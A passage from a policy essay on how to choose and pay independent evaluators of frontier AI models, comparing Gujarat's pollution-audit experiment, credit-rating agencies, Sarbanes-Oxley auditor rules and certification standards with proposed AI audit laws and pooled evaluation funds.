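Companies could avoid it by paying those staff the same total in cash. If a safety researcher earned a $300,000 salary and $500,000 a year in shares, the company could replace the shares with $500,000 in a diversified fund, released on the same schedule. She would still depend on the company for her salary, but a delayed launch would no longer wipe out part of her savings. The change would matter most for people who decide whether a model is safe to release. It is also easier for a listed company, because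 the market price shows what the shares are worth.

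## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

The best evidence favours having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, fixing the fee in advance, and having a second team recheck some of the work. An experiment in India that combined these changes cut false reports by about 80 percent. But American companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors and credit raters, and the new AI audit laws may well leave developers the same choice. A pooled fund could take that choice away from developers, but only if it can work in a market with very few developers and evaluators.

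### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Yet a plant could buy a report for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the samples.

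Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, picked at random, kept the old arrangement. For the others the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
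- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. This was nearly twice the usual price and enough to cover the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The best half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter 35,000.

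Near the end, the researchers ran the same rechecks at a sample of plants under the old system. About 29 percent of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely put a plant within the legal limit. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the rechecks. The rechecks found 59 percent of plants over the limit, while the auditors reported 7 percent.

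The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants with the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network that the economists belong to, puts the cut at 28 percent. Most of it came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. This result is less certain than the one on honest reporting, because the fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, and the share of readings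 within the limit hardly changed.

We don't know how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also expect the changes to depend on one another. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would choose lenient ones. If the regulator assigned auditors but nobody rechecked their work, plants could bribe them. Two comparisons that were not randomised give some clues about the individual changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, and auditors who had recently faced a recheck became more accurate, even at plants under the old system.

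The experiment therefore doesn't show that having someone other than the company pay is enough, and it may not even be necessary. When Gujarat reformed its audits statewide in 2015, it had software assign auditors at random and made plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require rechecks. The state apparently decided that a plant could pay for its own audit as long as it couldn't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

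Two of Gujarat's old safeguards, official certification of auditors and a limit on how long a firm may keep a client, are also common proposals for AI. Nearly a third of the readings in Gujarat were false while both were in place.

Rechecking would be harder in AI than in pollution audits, where a reading has a right answer, give or take some measurement error. A second evaluator could repeat Ruth's 20 attempts to break into the practice network and catch her if she had invented the results, but the two might still disagree about whether a success after a hint should count. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms taking part in the first year. Honest reports changed what plants did there because the regulator was prepared to act on them. It had cut off the water or power of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

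### Credit ratings and the issuer-pays model

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings. According to Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*, photocopiers helped end this in the 1970s by letting investors share ratings without paying. The agencies began charging the companies that issued bonds instead, an arrangement known as the issuer-pays model.

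Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20 percent of a rating category, and it occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. The increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

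When issuers pay for ratings, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that companies share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. It finds that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. Paying for a rating could both buy favour and improve the agency's information. An AI evaluator may likewise see more if it has a contract with the developer. That is a reason to guarantee access by law, so that evaluators don't need to be paid by the developer to get it.

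The pressure on the agencies grew when their business came to depend on a few large clients. Before 2008 they rated complex securities built from bundles of mortgages. Brookings explains that a few banks arranged almost all of these securities, so losing one bank meant losing a lot of income, and the banks could threaten to go elsewhere. By early 2007 these products brought in 53 percent of Moody's revenue, according to reporting cited by the Congressional Research Service (2024). Revenue at the three largest agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, according to a chart from a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee inquiry. Many of the top-rated securities collapsed when house prices fell.

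Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds did not have this problem, because thousands of companies issue them and no single one matters much to an agency. Evaluating frontier AI looks far more like rating mortgage securities, because an evaluator has only four or five possible clients.

The way credit rating agencies were paid was only one of several problems. The agencies skimped on staff, and their models used very little data from periods when house prices fell. Banks hired former agency analysts to design products that would get high ratings. Many investors also wanted generous ratings because the rules let them hold less capital against highly rated securities.

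That last point counts against simply making the people who use the judgement pay for it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which raters leaned towards what their investor clients would prefer, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. If a group of businesses that had already built products on Ruth's model paid for her report, they might not want bad news either.

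### Why the United States never assigned its raters

In 2010 Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed an independent board that would assign a rating agency to each new structured product, such as a bundle of mortgages. The Senate accepted the idea, but Congress weakened it in the final Dodd-Frank Act. The resulting provision, in the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the question and then create a system in which issuers could not select their initial rater, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate".

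That wording allowed the SEC not to act. It published its study in late 2012 without backing any approach, held a roundtable in May 2013, and then stopped. Ten years later, in the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*, a commissioner still described a rule on the issuer-pays conflict as being on the agency's agenda.

At the roundtable, S&P's president, Douglas Peterson, warned that the proposed system could be costly and slow and could create new conflicts (Carrier Management, 2013). Scott Garrett, a Republican congressman, objected that assigning an agency amounted to "a tacit endorsement" by the government, which would encourage investors to rely on ratings even more (Carrier Management, 2013).

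S&P had an obvious interest in keeping the existing system, but some of the objections were good. The SEC's study pointed out that issuers could still shop around by buying extra ratings to set beside the assigned one. There was also no agreed way to measure the agencies' accuracy, and a bad measure might have led them all to copy one another. An AI scheme would run into both problems. A developer could publish a flattering report from an evaluator it chose on the same day as the assigned one, and a body that assigned work on merit would first have to decide what a good evaluation looks like.

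Brookings still favours random assignment for structured products, where the incentives were worst, and would leave other ratings alone. Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international monitor of financial risks, is worried that firms in the $1.7 trillion private credit market still seek several ratings and use the most favourable.

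### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed for auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing it in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors but restricted the relationship in several ways.

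| Subject | Rule for auditors of listed companies | What the same rule would mean for Ruth's employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and pay | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | The developer's managers could not pick or dismiss it |
| Other services | The auditor may not sell the client bookkeeping, financial software design, valuations, internal audit and certain other services | It could not advise the developer on building the safeguards it tests |
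| Partner rotation | The lead and reviewing partners must leave the audit after five years, and SEC rules keep them off it for another five | Ruth would hand over to a colleague, but her employer could keep the client |
| Cooling-off period | A firm may not audit a company if one of its top executives or finance chiefs worked on that audit for the firm in the previous year | If the developer hired Ruth for a comparable safety post, it would have to find another evaluator for a time |

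The cooling-off rule leaves the auditor free to take a job at the company, but the company then has to find a new audit firm and the firm loses the client. Both therefore have a reason to discourage the move.

Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former SEC chairmen had spoken in favour of it, as Duflo and colleagues note. Changing the audit partner within the same firm brings in someone new to review the accounts. It does much less to reduce the financial conflict of interest, because the new partner has the same reason to keep a valuable client.

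Kalkar and colleagues would apply the ban on other services to independent verification organisations (IVOs), so an IVO could not sell advice or repairs to the companies it evaluates. The ban would be awkward for large consultancies such as Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic.

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Listed companies and securities brokers fund it through a compulsory levy, and the SEC approves its budget. The levy pays for inspecting auditors, but a listed developer still pays its own auditor directly.

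### Did the audit rules work?

The evidence is better for inspections than for rotation. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, and Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) used this to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests investors trusted the figures more.

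Gipper and Leuz, with Luzi Hail, later studied partner rotation in the United States. They found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from the fresh look a new partner was supposed to provide.

Research on consulting by auditors is more mixed than the Enron story suggests. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) found no clear link between companies later having to correct their accounts and what they had paid their auditors for designing financial software or for internal audit, two of the services Congress had just banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, possibly because the auditors learned something useful. But companies correct published accounts only when somebody finds a mistake, so the study could miss cases in which a well-paid auditor helped to hide one.

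Audits still have many faults after two decades of inspections by the PCAOB, which has legal powers and a steady income. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed, and in 39 percent a year later. The board picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the typical audit is probably better.

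Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Oversight of auditors is probably the part of Sarbanes-Oxley most worth copying. It resembles the rechecks in Gujarat and would be useful whoever chose the evaluator.

### Impartiality rules for certifiers

Manufacturers usually hire the companies that certify their products, from toys to electrical equipment. The international standard ISO/IEC 17065 allows this but sets rules meant to limit the effects on certifiers' impartiality. A certifier may not design, make or sell the kind of product it certifies for a client, or offer that client consultancy. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners, its finances and its staff's relationships. Employees who have advised on a product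 must stay out of the decision about certifying it for a set period, often two years.

The standard also bars anyone who carried out the evaluation from deciding whether to grant the certificate. If Ruth's employer followed this rule, she would run the tests and write up the evidence, and a colleague who hadn't spent three weeks with the developer's staff would decide what rating it justified. This change would cost little and require no new law.

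A certifier must also have a mechanism for safeguarding its impartiality, commonly a committee on which no single interest dominates. If managers ignore the committee's advice, its members can act independently, such as by informing the authorities.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are companies' procedures for handling the risks of their AI. It builds on the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which forbids certifiers from consulting for their clients and bars anyone who has advised a client from auditing that client for two years afterward. A certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but not that a particular model is safe.

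Neither standard prevents a company from choosing its certifier or switching to a more lenient one. Accreditation bodies are supposed to catch lax certifiers, and how well they do so depends heavily on how often they examine the certifiers' work as well as their paperwork.

### What the AI laws require

American legislators have moved quickly on AI audits. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of the laws and bills as of October 2026.

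| Law or bill | What it provides for | Who approves evaluators | Condition on independence in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted in July 2026 | Annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Not specified | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| California SB 813, enacted in September 2026 | Official status for IVOs, which developers need not use | Government Operations Agency | Applicants must demonstrate independence |
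| California AB 1405, enacted in September 2026 | A register that AI auditors must join by 2029 | Government Operations Agency | None listed |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted in May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection | None listed |
| Ohio HB 628, introduced in December 2025 | A voluntary licence for IVOs | Attorney general | Independence from the AI industry, with loss of the licence if it lapses |
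| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Assessments of very large frontier developers every six months | Commerce Department | None listed |

The comparison of laws lists no specific rule on whether evaluators may own shares in the developer, how much they may earn from it, what else they may sell it, or who picks the evaluator for each job. It also describes no law under which the state assigns an evaluator to a developer.

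Illinois comes closest with "financially independent", but the phrase is ambiguous. It would presumably bar an auditor who held a large stake in the developer. It probably can't forbid every fee from the developer, since somebody has to pay for the audit. But an auditor that gets 60 percent of its income from one developer is hardly independent, while one that gets 2 percent probably is. The state will need to set a limit somewhere between those figures by 2028.

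Official approval of evaluators does not stop companies from choosing a lenient one. The government had designated the rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities, and issuers chose among them. If Connecticut approves five IVOs, a company can ask around and hire the most lenient. It has some reason to, because Connecticut lets verified companies use the result as evidence in their defence in civil cases. Legal benefits encourage companies to volunteer for verification, but they also make a lenient verdict more valuable, much as the capital rules made high credit ratings more valuable.

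A federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go further by making IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Evaluators do need some protection, or a developer could threaten to sue over every harsh finding. But an evaluator chosen by the developer and protected from lawsuits over carelessness would have few reasons to be strict apart from its reputation and licence.

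### Two designs for a pooled fund

A pooled fund collects money from all developers, and chooses and pays the evaluators. METR's donation funding and Apollo's fixed fees also reduce an evaluator's dependence on developers, but developers still decide whom to invite.

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025 that leading AI companies voluntarily finance a shared fund for assessors. Each company would pay 0.05 percent of its investment in general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Assessors would have to rotate after a set period with one company and could report interference through a protected channel. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

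A voluntary industry fund would be quick to set up because it needs no legislation, but a company that disliked a report could stop contributing. If five companies each paid $10 million to $50 million a year, the fund would have $50 million to $250 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $200 million a year, on average, in their evaluation partnership alone. Developers could therefore outbid the fund for the best evaluators.

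Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fund. One body would decide which IVOs were qualified. A fund administrator, housed within that body but governed separately, would collect the fees and assign the work. IVOs would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose one. IVOs would be paid for reaching milestones, such as delivering the evidence, and would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or a long list of failures. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, so that neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block a repeat.

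They cite the PCAOB as a model, but the PCAOB has never assigned an auditor to a company, and its levy shows only that a government can make an industry pay for an overseer. Their better precedent is Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order a "skilled person" review of a financial firm and may appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. Gujarat's post-2015 system works similarly. A government could start with that arrangement for AI, assigning the evaluator and fixing the fee while the developer paid the bill, so that it wouldn't have to build a fund.

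### Scarce skill and slow assignment

Random assignment needs a large enough pool of eligible evaluators. Suppose six organisations can competently test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but two have recently consulted for the developer and a third shares an investor with it. That leaves three, and the developer could easily stay on friendly terms with all of them.

A draw among three would still help, because Ruth's employer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the developer's next evaluation however harsh her report was. Now, a harsh report might lose it the work. The administrator could also let IVOs form teams, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest, so that a small group with a rare skill wouldn't need to do everything itself. Kalkar and colleagues would also set aside some of the fund for training and new entrants, but this would take years to have much effect, and audits in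 Illinois begin in 2028.

An assigned evaluator may sometimes be worse than the one the developer would have picked. The developer knows which outsiders understand its systems, and an evaluator new to them may waste the first week learning where things are. But that same familiarity makes an evaluator easier to influence, and the developer and the public may disagree about which evaluator is best.

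Speed is a more practical difficulty. Leading labs release a new model about every two months on average, by a count that Kalkar and colleagues cite. If the administrator invited bids, compared them and heard objections for each model, the model might be released before an evaluator had tested it. Developers would complain about the delay, and there would be strong pressure to skip the process.

The solution is to assign evaluators to developers for a set period rather than model by model. The researchers in Gujarat allocated auditors once a year. An AI fund could do the same, with a reserve evaluator for each developer in case the first had a conflict of interest or too few staff. The evaluator would then have time to learn the developer's systems before a launch. A term of one or two years seems right, since a longer one would let the evaluator and developer get too comfortable with each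 other.

### Secrecy

Developers can reasonably object to giving access to evaluators they did not choose. An unreleased model is very valuable to a rival or a foreign government, and a detailed report on its hacking abilities could itself be dangerous.

Assigning an evaluator need not expose these secrets to more people, because the assigned evaluator can replace the one the developer would have chosen. Over time, though, more people will see them if evaluators rotate. Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on IVOs and their staff, controlled environments that limit copying, and legal penalties for leaks. They also think the fund administrator should not see findings, because it only needs to know whether the evaluator has reached a milestone. Withholding the findings is a sensible way to protect the developer, and it also makes it harder for the administrator to reward conclusions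 it likes.

Disputes are harder to resolve when a developer says that a record is too sensitive to show. Kalkar and colleagues would send these disputes to an arbitrator whose decision was final, and let the evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient. Allowing that report may matter more than the arbitration, because a developer has a reason to settle quickly if missing evidence counts against it.

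### Capture of the fund

Whoever controls a pooled fund controls the income of every evaluator it pays. Ruth's employer would need to please the administrator instead of the developer. An administrator who thought AI risks were exaggerated could favour evaluators who shared that view, and so could one who expected a catastrophe. Either bias would be worse than a single client's because it would affect the whole field.

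Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this with fixed terms for the committee that awards the work, published rules, and a ban on developers and IVOs helping to govern the fund. Their bidding system still gives the committee a lot of discretion. A lottery among all the bids that met the technical standard would give it less. The lottery would sometimes pass over the best bid, but that seems acceptable while nobody can reliably measure which evaluators are best. Their design also makes one organisation responsible for both licensing and funding. An IVO in a dispute with that organisation could lose both its licence and its income, so I would separate the two functions completely.

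The PCAOB's history shows that funding an overseer through a levy does not protect it from industry or political influence. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the information came from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate.

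An AI fund would be more exposed to pressure from its funders, because four or five very rich companies would supply nearly all its money. They could lobby to cut the fee or replace the administrator. A fee set by a formula in the law would help, since the companies would need to persuade Congress to change it and couldn't just pressure an official each year when the budget is set. The administrator should also publish every assignment and the evaluators who were eligible for it, so that outsiders could see if the same firm kept winning a supposedly random draw.
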